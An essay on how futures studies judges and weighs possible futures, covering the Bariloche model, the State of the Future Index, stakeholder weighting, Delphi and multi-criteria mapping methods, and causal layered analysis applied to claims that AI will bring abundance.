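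One participant was Johan Galtung, the Norwegian peace researcher. Ideas Bank's *60 Key Works* reports that Galtung rejected the usual division of labour, in which ideologists set values, scientists identify trends and politicians look for means. The project put his view into practice by asking the same people to do all three.

Bringing in scholars from other continents changed the list of values, which the Pittsburgh game had not done. But the list gives no way to rank futures when its four values conflict. For example, a treaty might prevent a war by leaving a conquered people under foreign rule, which is good for peace but bad for justice. The participants' books differed in this way. Richard Falk, an American jurist, wanted stronger world institutions, while the Indian political scientist Rajni Kothari put more emphasis on the autonomy of poorer countries. *From Values to the Challenge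 of a Good Future* (2014) observes that people make choices amid conflicting needs, values and aims.

### The Bariloche model

Researchers at the Fundación Bariloche in Argentina went much further in turning values into numbers. Their model grew out of a 1970 meeting in Rio de Janeiro about a world model that a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was building. The American group, whose model led to *The Limits to Growth* in 1972, warned that growing population and consumption would exhaust the planet. *Latin American World Model* (Grondona, 2025) describes the Argentine project as a response from the Third World that put social and political obstacles ahead of physical ones.

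Herrera, Scolnik and colleagues (1976), in *Catastrophe or New Society*, replied that the catastrophe had already arrived for most of humanity, in the form of hunger, illiteracy and early death. They called their model explicitly normative. They described a society they wanted, then used a mathematical model to test whether each part of the world had the resources to build it.

The society was egalitarian and, in their words, "essentially socialist". Every person had a right to food, housing, health care and education, because nobody can take a full part in social life without them. People would produce goods to meet social needs, not for profit. The authors declined to list which needs beyond the four basic ones were legitimate, because they feared the list would reflect their own preferences. Citizens would decide this through discussion, beginning in their workplaces. Land and factories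 would belong to neither private owners nor the state, and communities would decide how to manage them.

The model assumed that every country would begin moving towards this society in 1980. Herrera and colleagues asked only whether this was materially possible and did not examine how it might happen politically.

### Why the team maximised life expectancy

The model divided each region's economy into food, housing, education, capital goods (such as machinery) and everything else. Each region's workers and capital were limited, so the team needed a rule for dividing them among the five sectors.

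The team considered maximising GNP, as economic planners usually did, but output can grow while most people stay hungry. Maximising the satisfaction of basic needs was closer to their aims, but a planner can't add calories to houses and school places without deciding how much each is worth. Life expectancy at birth seemed to solve this. If the team could estimate how much each lengthened life, they could compare them in years. They also regarded a life as long as biology allows as an absolute right.

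Herrera and colleagues used statistics for many countries to estimate equations that predict life expectancy from school enrolment, houses per family, calories and protein per person, urbanisation, and the numbers working in farming and industry. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.95. They cautioned that this did not establish what caused people to live longer. The optimisation nevertheless treats the relationship as causal when it moves workers into house building to lengthen lives.

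From 1980 onwards, the program repeated four steps for each year and region:

1. It took the region's current population, workforce and capital.
2. It searched for the division of workers and capital among the five sectors that would give the highest life expectancy that year.
3. It calculated what each sector would produce, using the formula *output = capitalᵃ × wages¹⁻ᵃ*, where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the relative importance of capital. With this formula a poor region can make up for a lack of machinery by using more labour. Dividing output by unit costs gave the number of calories, houses and school places.
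4. It used these results to calculate life expectancy, births and the next year's population, and added new machinery to the region's capital after subtracting wear.

Under the search's limits, no sector could gain or lose more than 2 per cent of its workers in a year, investment could not exceed 25 per cent of output, and the supply of each basic need could not fall from one year to the next. When limits conflicted, the program relaxed most of them in a fixed order of priority.

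The team would have preferred to find the fastest route to a desired life expectancy, rather than the highest life expectancy each year. A plan that builds fertiliser factories now and houses later might reach the goal sooner but look worse for the first decade. The computers of the time were too slow to calculate the fastest route, so the team judged futures by the yearly figure instead and added limits to protect investment.

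### What the model found in each region

The minimum levels were 3,000 calories and 100 grams of protein per person per day, 12 years of schooling, and one adequate house per family. In the main run of the model, the regions reached them at very different times. The table gives output per person in 1960 dollars.

| Region | Year all needs are met | Output per person that year | Life expectancy in 1960 | Life expectancy at end of run |
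|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | First years of the run | – | 69 | 71 (2060) |
| Latin America | 1992 | $809 | 56 | 71 (2060) |
| Africa | 2008 | $559 | 43 | 70 (2060) |
| Asia | Never | – | 48 | 67 (2040) |

In Asia the food supply reached 2,800 calories a day in 1992 and stayed there until the mid-2020s, but farmers had cultivated all available land by 2010. Birth rates stayed high because the region was slow to meet basic needs, and the growing population needed more food, which became increasingly expensive to produce. That left less money for housing, and slower progress on housing kept birth rates high. When Herrera and colleagues assumed harvests of six tonnes per hectare instead of four, Asia met all its needs by 2020, although they expected food to run short again after 2060.

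They also varied other assumptions. If technological progress faded out by 2000, Latin America still met its basic needs, but later, and the economies of Africa and Asia eventually collapsed. Aid worth 2 per cent of the rich countries' output made little difference to when the poor regions met their needs, except that Asia solved its housing problem about 15 years earlier.

Income distribution mattered far more. If incomes stayed as unequal as they were in the 1960s, average output would have to rise much higher before the poorest fifth could afford the basics. Africa would reach that point in 2046 instead of 2008, and Latin America in 2043 instead of 1992. This is probably the model's most useful result for judging futures, because it quantifies how much longer the poor would wait as a result of one value choice. The estimate depends on the assumption that an economy would grow equally fast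 under either distribution, which critics of socialism would dispute. Herrera and colleagues said they assumed equality mainly out of a sense of justice, not for economic reasons.

### What life expectancy left out

The measure failed worst in the results for Asia. Between 2020 and 2040 the daily food supply fell by almost a quarter, to about 2,130 calories, and was heading for levels on which people cannot survive, yet life expectancy rose by half a year. The equation added up the effects of food, housing and schooling, so more houses and school places could make up for a lack of food, even one that would kill people. Herrera and colleagues noticed the problem and stopped the run at 2040, saying that the figures after that had no meaning.

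The rule that no basic need should be less well met than the year before did not prevent this, because the program could relax every limit except those on how fast workers and capital moved between sectors.

Projected life expectancy in rich countries rose only from 71.2 years in 1980 to 71.4 in 2060, while output per person more than tripled. Two very different futures for a rich country could therefore score almost the same on this measure. The team also wrongly assumed that about 75 years was close to the biological limit for average life expectancy, which has since passed 84 in Japan.

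Life expectancy, the model's measure, left out most of what made the proposed society attractive to its authors. The model assumed equality and participation, so its results could not show their loss. A dictatorship that fed, housed and schooled its people just as well would have scored the same. The model also assumed that all new houses would go in settlements large enough for a school and a clinic. That may well lengthen lives, but some farming families would lose a way of life they valued, and the model did not count that loss. The team did protect freedom in one case, by ruling out compulsory birth control however much it might have helped. They added a separate rule for this because the life expectancy measure gave them no reason to exclude it.

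### The State of the Future Index

Some futures researchers combine many measures because any single one is narrow. Theodore Gordon, who had worked with Helmer on the 1964 Delphi study, developed the State of the Future Index in 2000 for the Millennium Project, an international futures research organisation. The Millennium Project's *World Building State of the Future Index* describes it as a way to study how changes in one variable affect the rest. The 2015 version combined 28 variables, and the version in South Asia Foresight Network's *State of the Future 20.0* has 29 and looks ahead to 2035. The variables have included infant mortality, literacy, income inequality, terrorism and the share of women in parliaments.

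Analysts usually collect at least 20 years of data on each variable and forecast it for the next ten. Di Berardo (2022), in *2030 State of the Future Index*, explains that the Millennium Project asks expert panels to judge the best and worst plausible values ten years from now, as well as how important each variable is. *Producing State of the Future Indexes Using the International Futures Model* (2024) gives the calculation. For each variable, the analyst works out how far the value lies along the range from worst to best:

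> position = (value − worst) / (best − worst)

A variable's worst value scores 0 and its best scores 1, even when lower is better, as with infant mortality. The analyst multiplies each variable's score by its weight, adds the results, and divides the total by the total for a reference year to get the index. An index above 1 means the outlook is better than in the reference year.

Suppose an index has only two variables, life expectancy and literacy, and weights them equally. Life expectancy is 72 years, and the panel's worst and best values are 65 and 85, so its position on that range is 0.35. Literacy is 86 per cent on a range from 60 to 100, which gives 0.65. The weighted total is 0.50. Forecasters expect life expectancy to fall to 70 in ten years and literacy to rise to 98 per cent. The positions become 0.25 and 0.95, the total is 0.60, and the index is 0.60 divided by 0.50, or 1.20. The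 index therefore shows a 20 per cent improvement even though life expectancy is expected to fall by two years.

A different panel might think that only life expectancies from 69 to 74 years are plausible within a decade. Its position then falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the total falls from 0.625 to 0.575, and the index is 0.92. With the same forecasts and weights, an improvement of 20 per cent has become a decline of 8 per cent, because narrowing the range made each year of life count four times as much. Panels that set best and worst values are therefore also setting weights, perhaps without meaning to. A score of 0 marks the worst value that experts think plausible, not the point at which life becomes intolerable.

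In *State of the Future Index*, the Millennium Project concedes that the calculation involves many subjective decisions, that gains in some areas can hide losses in others, and that a global figure can mask regional differences. It still considers the index useful for comparing policies. The separate forecasts are probably more informative for that purpose than the total. *State of the Future Index (28 variables)* presents them in two groups, improving and declining, so readers can see what is getting worse.

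### Minimum levels and quantities to maximise

The Bariloche equation and the State of the Future Index share the weakness of letting plenty of one good thing make up for a severe lack of another. A threshold prevents this by setting a minimum that a future must reach on some criterion before its other advantages count.

The choice of values can change which future is judged best. Suppose a panel scores three futures for a country from 0 to 100 on food, schooling and housing.

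| Future | Food | Schooling | Housing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 95 | 95 | 73 |
| B | 65 | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| C | 75 | 55 | 55 | 62 |

If the country maximises the average score, it chooses A, where people have good schools and houses but too little to eat. If it requires at least 50 on every criterion and then takes the highest average, it rules out A and chooses B. If it raises the minimum for food to 70, only C qualifies. People who agree on every score in the table could therefore still choose three different futures if they use different rules.

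Thresholds suit things that people cannot do without. When Africa's economy collapsed in the program's run without technological progress, Herrera and colleagues remarked that a real society would put all its effort into food and basic services and cut back on everything else. That society would be applying a threshold, which the program did not do.

Strict thresholds can lead to absurd choices. If the minimum is 50 for every value, a future that scores 50 throughout is chosen over one that scores 49 on food and 100 on everything else. Thresholds also give no answer when no available future meets them, which may be the case for a country that is already poor. One can then choose the future with the smallest total shortfall, but adding up shortfalls in food and housing again requires deciding how much each is worth. Like a list of disasters to avoid, thresholds also give no reason to prefer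 one adequate future to another.

For these reasons, planners often combine the two rules by setting minimum levels first and then maximising something among the futures that meet them. Each good on MacAskill's list of "societal primary goods" for a transition to advanced AI could also be treated under either rule, as a minimum to meet or a quantity to increase without limit.

Somebody also has to set each minimum, and what a country can afford tends to influence the choice. The Bariloche team wanted the same final housing standard everywhere, but their standard house was far beyond what Africa and Asia could pay for in 1980. So they started those regions with a smaller, cheaper house, at 7 square metres per person, and raised the standard over 20 years.

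## Whose preferences count, and how much

The Bariloche team chose life expectancy as its measure, and the Millennium Project's expert panels decide how important each variable is. Someone who would have chosen differently can fairly ask why these people's preferences should count for more than anyone else's. Deciding whose preferences count in judging futures, and how much, is called stakeholder weighting.

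Weighting involves two choices that people often treat as one. They are how much each criterion should count, such as low electricity bills against an unspoilt landscape, and how much each person or group should count. A county that weights criteria by sending every household a questionnaire and averaging the replies has also made the second choice, because it has given equal weight to everyone who replied and none to everyone who didn't.

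### The weighted sum

Planners usually combine scores and weights by adding them up. Coburn, Stirling and Bone (2025), in *Multicriteria Mapping Manual*, give the formula for one person:

> total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each *s* is the future's score on one criterion, and each *w* is the weight that the person puts on that criterion. The weights add up to 1. If someone gives cost 24 points of importance and public health 12, the weights are two-thirds and one-third. To combine several groups, a planner gives each group a weight *v*, makes these weights add up to 1 as well, and repeats the calculation with the groups' totals:

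> combined total = v₁T₁ + v₂T₂ + v₃T₃

Suppose a county has to choose between a future with many wind farms and one with a single nuclear power station. Everyone agrees that wind scores 80 out of 100 for low bills and 40 for landscape, while nuclear scores 50 for low bills and 80 for landscape, but three groups weight the two criteria differently.

| Group | Weight on low bills | Weight on landscape | Total for wind | Total for nuclear |
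|---|---|---|---|---|
| Townspeople | 0.9 | 0.1 | 76 | 53 |
| Villagers | 0.2 | 0.8 | 48 | 74 |
| Local firms | 0.7 | 0.3 | 68 | 59 |

If each group counts for a third, wind wins by 64 to 62. If the villagers count for 40 per cent and the other two groups for 30 per cent each, nuclear wins by 63.2 to 62.4. Changing the weights on criteria can also reverse the result. If the three groups count equally but the firms lower their weight on bills from 0.7 to 0.6, nuclear wins by 63 to 62.7.

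A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with other weights and scores to find out where the ranking changes. Nuclear overtakes wind once the villagers count for more than about 38 per cent, with the rest split equally between the other groups. Under equal weights, the two futures would tie if wind's landscape score were 35 instead of 40. If every seriously proposed set of weights had produced the same winner, the county could have stopped arguing about them. But its decision depends on whether the villagers deserve slightly more than a third of the say, which the analysis cannot settle.

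People choosing weights also need to know how much the options differ on each criterion. Coburn and colleagues point out that a lot of an unimportant thing can matter more than a little of an important one. A villager may care more about landscape than about money in general. But if the nuclear plan would add £900 a year to her bills, and the wind plan would put only two turbines behind a distant hill, she may sensibly give bills the higher weight. Asking "How important is landscape to you?" in a questionnaire, without describing the difference at stake, therefore produces weights with no clear meaning.

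### Turoff's policy Delphi

The Delphi study that Helmer and Gordon presented in 1964 treated agreement among experts as a sign of accuracy. In 1969 Murray Turoff, an American systems analyst, introduced a version meant to bring out disagreement instead. He describes this version, the policy Delphi, in a chapter of *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975). In his view, a policy issue is one "for which there are no experts, only informed advocates and referees". An engineer can estimate what a reactor will cost, but someone who says the county should build it is an advocate. A policy Delphi is meant to give a decision-maker all the options and the best arguments about them, and the panel does not make the decision.

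A panel usually has between 10 and 50 members, who answer questionnaires anonymously so that a junior official can contradict a senior one. The exercise has six stages:

1. The organisers state the issue.
2. They list the options, and the panellists add others.
3. The panellists rate the options, which shows where they agree and where they don't.
4. Those who disagree give their reasons.
5. The panellists rate these reasons for importance, and for how confident they are that each one is true.
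6. They rate the options again in the light of the reasons.

Panellists rate each option's desirability, from "very desirable" to "very undesirable", and its feasibility, from "definitely feasible" to "definitely unfeasible". They may decline to judge, but they can't choose a neutral answer, because Turoff wanted them to think until they could take a side. Separate ratings show whether panellists dislike an option or want it but think it impossible. If they want it but think it impossible, the panel can then discuss how to remove the obstacle.

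The two ratings are not fully independent. Under Turoff's definition, a "definitely feasible" option must face no political roadblocks and be acceptable to the public. A panellist who wants a carbon tax may therefore rate it unfeasible because she expects other people to dislike it. If she is wrong, the panel will have recorded opposition that does not exist. Organisers could avoid this by asking separately whether an option is technically possible and whether people would accept it.

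An average can also hide a conflict between groups. Jerry Schneider, who used the method for transport planning around Seattle, proposed measuring this conflict by adding up the differences between each pair of groups' average votes. Suppose 1 means very desirable and 4 very undesirable, and three groups' average votes on a new motorway are 1.2, 3.6 and 1.8. The overall average is 2.2, which suggests mild approval. The differences are 2.4, 0.6 and 1.8, so the measure of conflict is 4.8. If all three groups had averaged 2.2, the overall average would have been the same, but the measure of conflict would have been zero.

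Turoff estimated that all six stages would take five rounds of questionnaires, but most organisers save time by preparing the obvious issues and options themselves and stopping after three or four rounds. In the second round, people with strong views tend to assume that their opponents have misunderstood the problem and that a few comments will correct them. They realise that the other side thinks it has good reasons too only when the third questionnaire arrives, and then they start to take more care over their own. Ending the exercise after that round weakens the debate, because the panellists have only just begun to answer one another.

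San Mateo County in California used an early version to consider how its government should work. A consultant, Emory Curtis, recruited about 80 people from the county's many constituencies. They rated many options on a seven-point scale of agreement, and Curtis added more options after the first round. The exercise produced some new proposals and showed where people agreed. But it did not explore why they disagreed, so the county had no way to resolve their disputes.

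In 1970 the Office of Emergency Preparedness, part of the American president's staff, worked with RAND on a study of civil defence that corrected this fault. The organisers began with about 70 items, had panellists choose between phrases such as "should" and "should not", and asked them for the strongest arguments on each side. The panellists wrote about eight times as much as they had been given to read. Somebody has to shorten this material, and an organiser who drops an argument or words it badly can weaken one side without changing any votes. Turoff recommended at least two organisers so that each could check the other.

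### Multi-criteria mapping

Andy Stirling, a researcher on science policy at the University of Sussex, developed multi-criteria mapping to show how the ranking of options changes with the point of view. Participants choose their own criteria as well as their own scores and weights, usually in an interview of two to three hours. The interview has five steps, and the participant can go back to an earlier one at any time:

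1. The participant looks at a set of core options that everyone in the project assesses, and may add others.
2. The participant names the criteria that matter to them.
3. For each criterion, the participant gives every option a pessimistic and an optimistic score, and explains what would make it turn out badly or well.
4. The participant weights the criteria.
5. The software shows the resulting totals, and the participant considers whether they are a fair picture of what they think.

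A participant may also name principles that no advantage can outweigh. Coburn and colleagues give the example of torturing children for profit, which hardly anyone would accept however large the profit. An option that breaks a participant's principle is ruled out for that participant and left out of the weighted sum. A principle therefore works like the minimum levels in the last section, except that each participant sets their own.

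Each criterion has two scores, so an option's total is a range. A villager's totals might run from 35 to 60 for wind and from 50 to 75 for nuclear. She prefers nuclear in most circumstances, but the ranges overlap, so she would prefer wind if the wind farms went well and the power station went badly. Another participant might have the same ranges with wind and nuclear swapped. Analysts can group participants and compare the groups, but they keep each person's results and reasons. The county would learn that its townspeople and villagers disagree, and why, whereas the weighted sum gave it only the figures 64 and 62.

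Like the State of the Future Index, the software rescales scores to run from 0 to 1, but the end points are the worst and best of the options being compared. Adding an option can therefore reverse the order of the others, even if the new option ranks last. Suppose a participant gives bills a weight of 0.6 and landscape 0.4, and compares only wind and nuclear, using the county's scores. Wind is better on bills and worse on landscape, so it gets 0.6 and nuclear gets 0.4. The participant then adds a gas plant that scores 20 for bills and 75 for landscape. Bills now range from 20 to 80, which puts nuclear halfway up that scale and raises its total to 0.7, above wind, which stays at 0.6. Gas gets only 0.35.

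The participant can prevent this by reconsidering the weights. The gap between the best and worst options on bills has doubled, so bills should count for twice as much relative to landscape, giving weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Wind then leads nuclear by 0.75 to 0.625, as it should. Interviewers can rely on this remedy only if participants understand that a weight refers to the gap between the best and worst options.

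The University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping* describes one of the method's largest applications, a study of how to respond to obesity. The European Commission funded the study from 2003 to 2006. Erik Millstone led 27 researchers in nine countries, who interviewed more than 180 people. Each participant assessed 12 strategies, including food labels, limits on advertising, taxes, transport planning and reform of European farm subsidies, and could add variants. Participants generally rated education and information well and substitutes for sugar and fat badly. This agreement is informative because they did not have to use the same criteria. People who want different things from a policy may still have reason to support the same one.

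Participants can adjust their weights until the ranking looks right to them. A lobbyist could therefore choose weights that produce the answer her employer wants. Coburn and colleagues do not let interviewers stop her, but they advise them to ask for her reasons and to note any suspicion privately afterwards. They regard mapping as a way to explore a question, in which the numbers matter no more than the reasons. The lobbyist still has to put her argument for the weights on record, where other people can challenge it.

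### Citizens' visions and experts' recommendations

Both methods start from options that somebody has already listed. CIVISTI, short for Citizen Visions on Science, Technology and Innovation, began with what citizens hoped for. The European Commission funded the project from 2008 to 2011 to find subjects for European research, and the Danish Board of Technology, which had long experience of consulting the public on technology, coordinated it. It had three main steps:

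1. Organisers in Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta each brought together about 25 citizens of different ages and backgrounds. In small groups, the citizens described the lives they wanted people to have several decades later. Together they wrote 69 visions.
2. Experts studied the visions and turned them into 30 recommendations for research and policy, on subjects such as public transport and ageing.
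3. The recommendations went back to the citizens, who judged whether they were faithful to the visions and which were the most important.

The third step lets citizens check how experts have interpreted their visions, which ordinary consultations do not. Suppose a group imagines a town where old people are never lonely, and an expert recommends research on companion robots. The citizens may reply that they had neighbours in mind. Without this step, policymakers would have been told that the public wanted robots.

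The experts still had considerable influence in the middle of the process. If they wrote no recommendation for a vision, the citizens had none to vote for in the third step. The citizens could reject the proposed robots more easily than they could write a research programme on neighbourliness themselves. The 69 visions also came from groups that had to agree on a text, which probably favoured hopes that nobody in the group strongly opposed.

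Using panels of equal size is also a choice about weights. Hungary had more than 20 times as many people as Malta, so adding up the panels' votes gives each Maltese citizen more than 20 times the weight of each Hungarian. This gives equal weight to countries rather than to people, which may be right if the purpose is to hear from different countries.

### Equal weights, experts and the people most affected

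Equal weights are attractive because nobody has to explain why one person is worth more than another. They are also harder to manipulate than weights that officials set case by case. But planners first have to decide whether to give equal weight to each group or to each person. Suppose the county has 45,000 townspeople, 4,000 villagers and 1,000 owners of firms. If each group counts equally, wind wins by only two points. If each person counts equally, the townspeople get 90 per cent of the weight, and wind wins by 74 to 55. Coburn and colleagues treat all participants equally by default, but describe this as only one of many reasonable positions.

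The case for giving experts more weight depends on what they are judging. An engineer knows more than a shopkeeper about what a reactor will cost, but not about how much a view of the hills is worth. In the formula, expertise is a reason to give someone more influence over *s* but not over *w* or *v*.

In practice, experts often influence all three. *Issues Mapping* argues that experts' values often go unexamined because of a common assumption that scientists evaluate technologies by the facts and laypeople by their values. Engineers who leave landscape out of a study give it a weight of zero, and may regard this as a technical decision. For this reason, Mayer and Stirling (2004) argue in *GM crops* that experts alone should not decide which questions a study addresses or what it compares.

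Keeping experts and laypeople apart for part of the process makes each group's influence easier to see. STEPS Centre's *Methods vignettes* describes deliberative mapping, in which a group of citizens and a group of specialists assess the same options in parallel and meet along the way. Researchers have used it to consider Britain's shortage of donor kidneys and the disposal of its radioactive waste. Similarly, the organisers of a 1970s Delphi study on the Great Lakes showed panellists one summary of everyone's forecasts and another of forecasts by those who rated their own competence highly. Readers could then see whether expertise made a difference before deciding how much to trust it.

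The people most affected by a decision have a different claim to extra weight. A villager with a turbine 600 metres from her bedroom has more at stake than a townsman who will save £40 a year. The weighted sum does not show this, because each person's weights add up to 1. Two people who divide their weights the same way get the same totals, even if one could lose her home's value and the other hardly cares about the outcome. Giving the villager extra weight would put her larger stake back into the calculation.

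Giving more weight to the people most affected would also give everyone a reason to exaggerate. Some effects, such as those of climate change, are spread thinly over millions of people, who could easily lose to a small group with a vivid complaint even though the millions lose more in total. People not yet born may be affected more than anyone and can't take part, though some Japanese towns have asked residents to speak for them. Planners can sometimes protect the most affected without changing the weights, for example by setting a minimum distance between turbines and houses or by paying compensation. When a few people face severe harm, this works better than giving them an extra 7 per cent of the vote, which might still leave them on the losing side.

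I would not expect any single rule to settle these claims, because each is right about a different part of the problem.

### What Arrow's theorem implies

It is tempting to look for a voting rule that would make these judgments unnecessary. Suppose the county also considers gas, and the three groups rank the options as follows:

- Townspeople: wind, gas, nuclear
- Villagers: nuclear, wind, gas
- Firms: gas, nuclear, wind

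Two of the three groups prefer wind to gas, two prefer gas to nuclear, and two prefer nuclear to wind. Whichever future the county chooses, a majority of the groups would prefer another.

The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is general. When there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking and also meet three conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must place it higher. The collective order of two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two. And no single person's preferences may always prevail.

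The theorem applies only to choices among three or more options. With two options, majority rule meets all the conditions. Majority rule also works with more options if people's preferences follow a suitable pattern, as when everyone ranks possible tax rates by how close they are to their own favourite. The theorem does not show that collective judgments are meaningless or that all voting rules are equally bad.

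Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings, so it does not directly apply to the weighted sum, which uses scores. Scores let a planner account for how strongly people prefer one future to another. But the planner has to assume that ten points mean as much for a villager as for a townsman, and no measurement establishes that. Coburn and colleagues conclude from rational choice theory that there can be no "single definitive" rational way to aggregate differing values. That is a good reason not to present the county's 64 to 62 result as the will of the people, but the county still has to choose a rule to decide what to build.

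### Selection as a hidden weight

People left out of a study have a weight of zero, and in any average a group's weight is set by how many of its members take part. If the county invites 12 townspeople, 16 villagers and 12 owners of firms and counts them equally, the groups' weights are 30, 40 and 30 per cent, and nuclear wins. If four villagers then stop answering the questionnaires, each group has 12 people and wind wins, though no one has changed their mind. The organisers could still truthfully report that every participant counted equally.

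Turoff observed that when organisers ignore a strong minority, its members often leave, and those who remain reach an artificial consensus. He also noted that sponsors usually have candidates in mind for a panel. In a 1968 American study, the National Industrial Conference Board, a business research organisation, asked 70 people it considered distinguished to rank the country's main concerns. The panel was uneven, with 17 people from the economy, business and labour, but only six from government, law and politics, and four from international security. Most of the panellists were chief executives or directors. They ranked division in American society first, law and order fifth and the economy seventh. They did not simply put their own fields first, but poor Americans might have ranked law and order, or the economy, quite differently.

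One defence of these methods, from Turoff, is that a policy Delphi collects arguments for a decision-maker and does not claim to measure public opinion. One good advocate may be enough to get an argument considered, and Turoff advised organisers to include a few devil's advocates. This defence works as long as nobody uses the votes, but once a minister says that 70 per cent of the panel supported a plan, the panel's composition matters a great deal.

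Stirling and his colleagues similarly aim for the full range of views instead of a representative sample. They ask early participants who is missing, and check the list against the people likely to win or lose from each option. For controversial subjects, they suggest that an outside panel oversee the choice of participants. Since they do not need to average the results, adding ten industrialists gives industry's view little extra weight. But a missing view still gets no weight, and early participants may not know the people whom nobody consults.

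CIVISTI recruited ordinary citizens of varied backgrounds, which makes it harder for organisations with an interest in the outcome to fill the seats. But 25 people cannot reflect every minority in a country, and people with night shifts or small children are less likely to give up a weekend.

Organisers can't solve the problem by inviting everyone. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, notes that group studies give a partial view if they include too few kinds of people and become unmanageable if they include too many. Defenders of group studies often point out, correctly, that elections and committees have the same difficulty, but this only shows that those alternatives need the same scrutiny.

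Organisers can at least publish how many people they invited from each group, how many declined and how many left, and then recalculate the results with different group weights. In the county's case, readers would see that the absence of four villagers had decided the result. A minister who reads a map of separate rankings and then chooses wind has also weighted the groups, though implicitly, so she should have to say whose ranking she followed and why.

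## Who can challenge an image of the future

Senior managers at Southern Cross University in Australia held a workshop about a cut in government funding. The method they used should have led them to question how they thought about money and education. Inayatullah reports in *Poststructuralism as method* that they found this nearly impossible, because the jobs of everyone in the room depended on that way of thinking. They still produced four scenarios and agreed on a preferred future that combined a virtual university with core Enlightenment values.

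The managers participated fully, but they could hardly contest the premises of the discussion. Contestability is the degree to which people who disagree with a judgment can see its premises, object to them and change the result. Suppose a county invites 500 residents to decide where its wind turbines should go, and follows their advice on every site. A resident who thinks the county should use less electricity instead has taken part, but nobody at the meeting has the power to consider her objection.

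People can also challenge a judgment they took no part in making. If the county publishes its weights and has to answer objections, a villager who never attended a meeting can show that the result depends on one doubtful number.

It is harder to tell whether an objection can change the result. A council that receives 200 objections and keeps its plan may have ignored them, or the objections may have been bad. It helps if the council has to give reasons for rejecting each objection, and if somebody other than the plan's authors can order a change. Contestability also has drawbacks. People with money and lawyers can object more easily than people who work two jobs, and those who like things as they are can use repeated objections to block any change.

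### One group's future presented as everyone's

Critical futures studies is a school that examines who gains from an image of the future and whose ideas it leaves out. In an essay on the field's methods, Greenacre quotes Inayatullah's description of the school's task as "to make the universal particular". For example, futurists often forecast population, and anyone who accepts such a forecast has already accepted that the number of people is the problem. Inayatullah asks why futurists count a "population" and not a community, and why they treat growth rates as more important than levels of consumption.

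A workshop with Queensland Advocacy Incorporated, an Australian organisation for people with disabilities, shows why this matters for judging futures. In one workshop scenario, genetic technology eliminates disabilities. The scenario counted as negative for people with disabilities, because society would still not have accepted bodies like theirs. Many people would call the same future progress, and a planner who had listed "fewer disabilities" as an obvious improvement would have missed this objection.

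Sardar (1993), in *Colonising the future*, argued that futures studies itself was becoming a tool for colonising the future of non-Western cultures, as other disciplines had colonised their history and their present. Much of his evidence came from reading lists. A 1977 textbook by Edward Cornish, the president of the World Future Society, recommended eleven masters of the field, all white and only one a woman. Its bibliography of 119 works included no non-Western writers.

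Sardar's best example is *What Futurists Believe*, a 1989 book by Joseph Coates and Jennifer Jarratt. They recruited ten business subscribers and offered them a list of 125 futurists. Their most important criterion was that a futurist should have something relevant to say to corporations. They ended up with 17 white men, most of them American, with an average age of 58. They left out non-Westerners on the grounds that they were less well known to American futurists. Yet the title suggests that the book covers futurists in general.

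Sardar thought such lists perpetuate themselves because bibliographers list the writers they know, textbook authors rely on the bibliographies, and students then cite the writers in the textbooks. Michael Marien, who edited the field's main bibliography, admitted in its pages that it mostly covered American work on American problems, but said this resulted from practical limits and implied no American superiority. Sardar accepted that the bias was unintended but answered that it had the same effect as a deliberate one.

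This evidence shows convincingly whom the field read and cited, but it gives less support to the claim that futures studies was colonising anyone. For instance, Sardar says that an American government report set the priorities of national plans in Malaysia, China and Mexico, but his only source for this is the report itself.

Class and money can narrow an image of the future as much as culture does. *Future as fantasy* (2001) argues that "pro-rich and corporate concerns" dominate the field alongside Western ones. Slaughter (2021), in *Stumbling towards the light*, recalls annoying his colleagues with the idea that specific social interests permeate all futures work, whatever its quality. He also thought the "megatrends" that futurists liked to announce had at least as much to do with ways of seeing as with events.

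Slaughter's claim also applies to his own work. Sardar criticised him for describing a future "wisdom culture" without citing any non-Western writers, while Aboriginal Australians were struggling to keep such a culture alive outside his office in Melbourne. But if interests permeate all futures work, finding an interest behind a claim is a reason to check the claim, but not enough to reject it.

### Causal layered analysis

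Inayatullah developed causal layered analysis to do this checking in a group. Participants examine an issue at four layers, asking at each what the problem is, what would solve it and who could act.

A 1993 workshop in Thailand discussed Bangkok's traffic. In the first layer, the public account or "litany", the problem was congestion and pollution, and the solution was to hire transport consultants. In the second, social causes, the problem was a shortage of roads, and the solution was to build more. In the third, worldview, participants blamed a growth model inherited from colonialism, in which wealth and status belong to the big city. The solution was to value local traditions and decentralise the economy, so that people would not feel they had to leave the countryside. The fourth layer is myth and metaphor, the images beneath a worldview. For example, at a 1994 seminar on falling enrolments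 at Southern Cross University, participants contrasted the university as a prison with the university as a garden of knowledge.

The same steps can be applied to the claim that AI will bring abundance:

1. **Public account.** People hear that AI will make nearly everything cheap, often with a forecast of economic growth attached. They argue about how much and how soon. If the problem is delay, the solution is for companies to build faster.
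2. **Social causes.** Participants ask why things are scarce now and who would receive the gains. AI might make legal advice almost free without making any more land in the middle of London, so rents could rise while other prices fell. People who live on wages would need another income if employers stopped needing them. Solutions include taxes, shares in AI companies and house building, and they require governments, firms and unions to work together.
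3. **Worldview.** The American investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that "everything good is downstream of growth", a line quoted by Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*. Others think a good life depends more on duties to family, on spiritual discipline or on knowing when one has enough. Milojevic and Inayatullah (2003), in *Futures Dreaming*, find a similar contrast in science fiction, where Western writers have tended to imagine technology creating the good society and non-Western writers have looked more to the perfection of the self. Participants at this layer ask what there should be an abundance of.
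4. **Myth.** Abundance suggests a horn of plenty, which pours out goods while people hold out their hands. A group might replace it with a village well. Villagers dig a well together, agree on rules for using it and have to keep it clean.

Participants then have to go back up through the layers. Otherwise, Inayatullah warns, they will have better categories but no wiser policies. With the well in mind, they might ask who makes the rules for using AI systems and who can change them. They might also want the public account to use different figures, such as hours of free time or the share of households that can afford their rent, instead of output per person.

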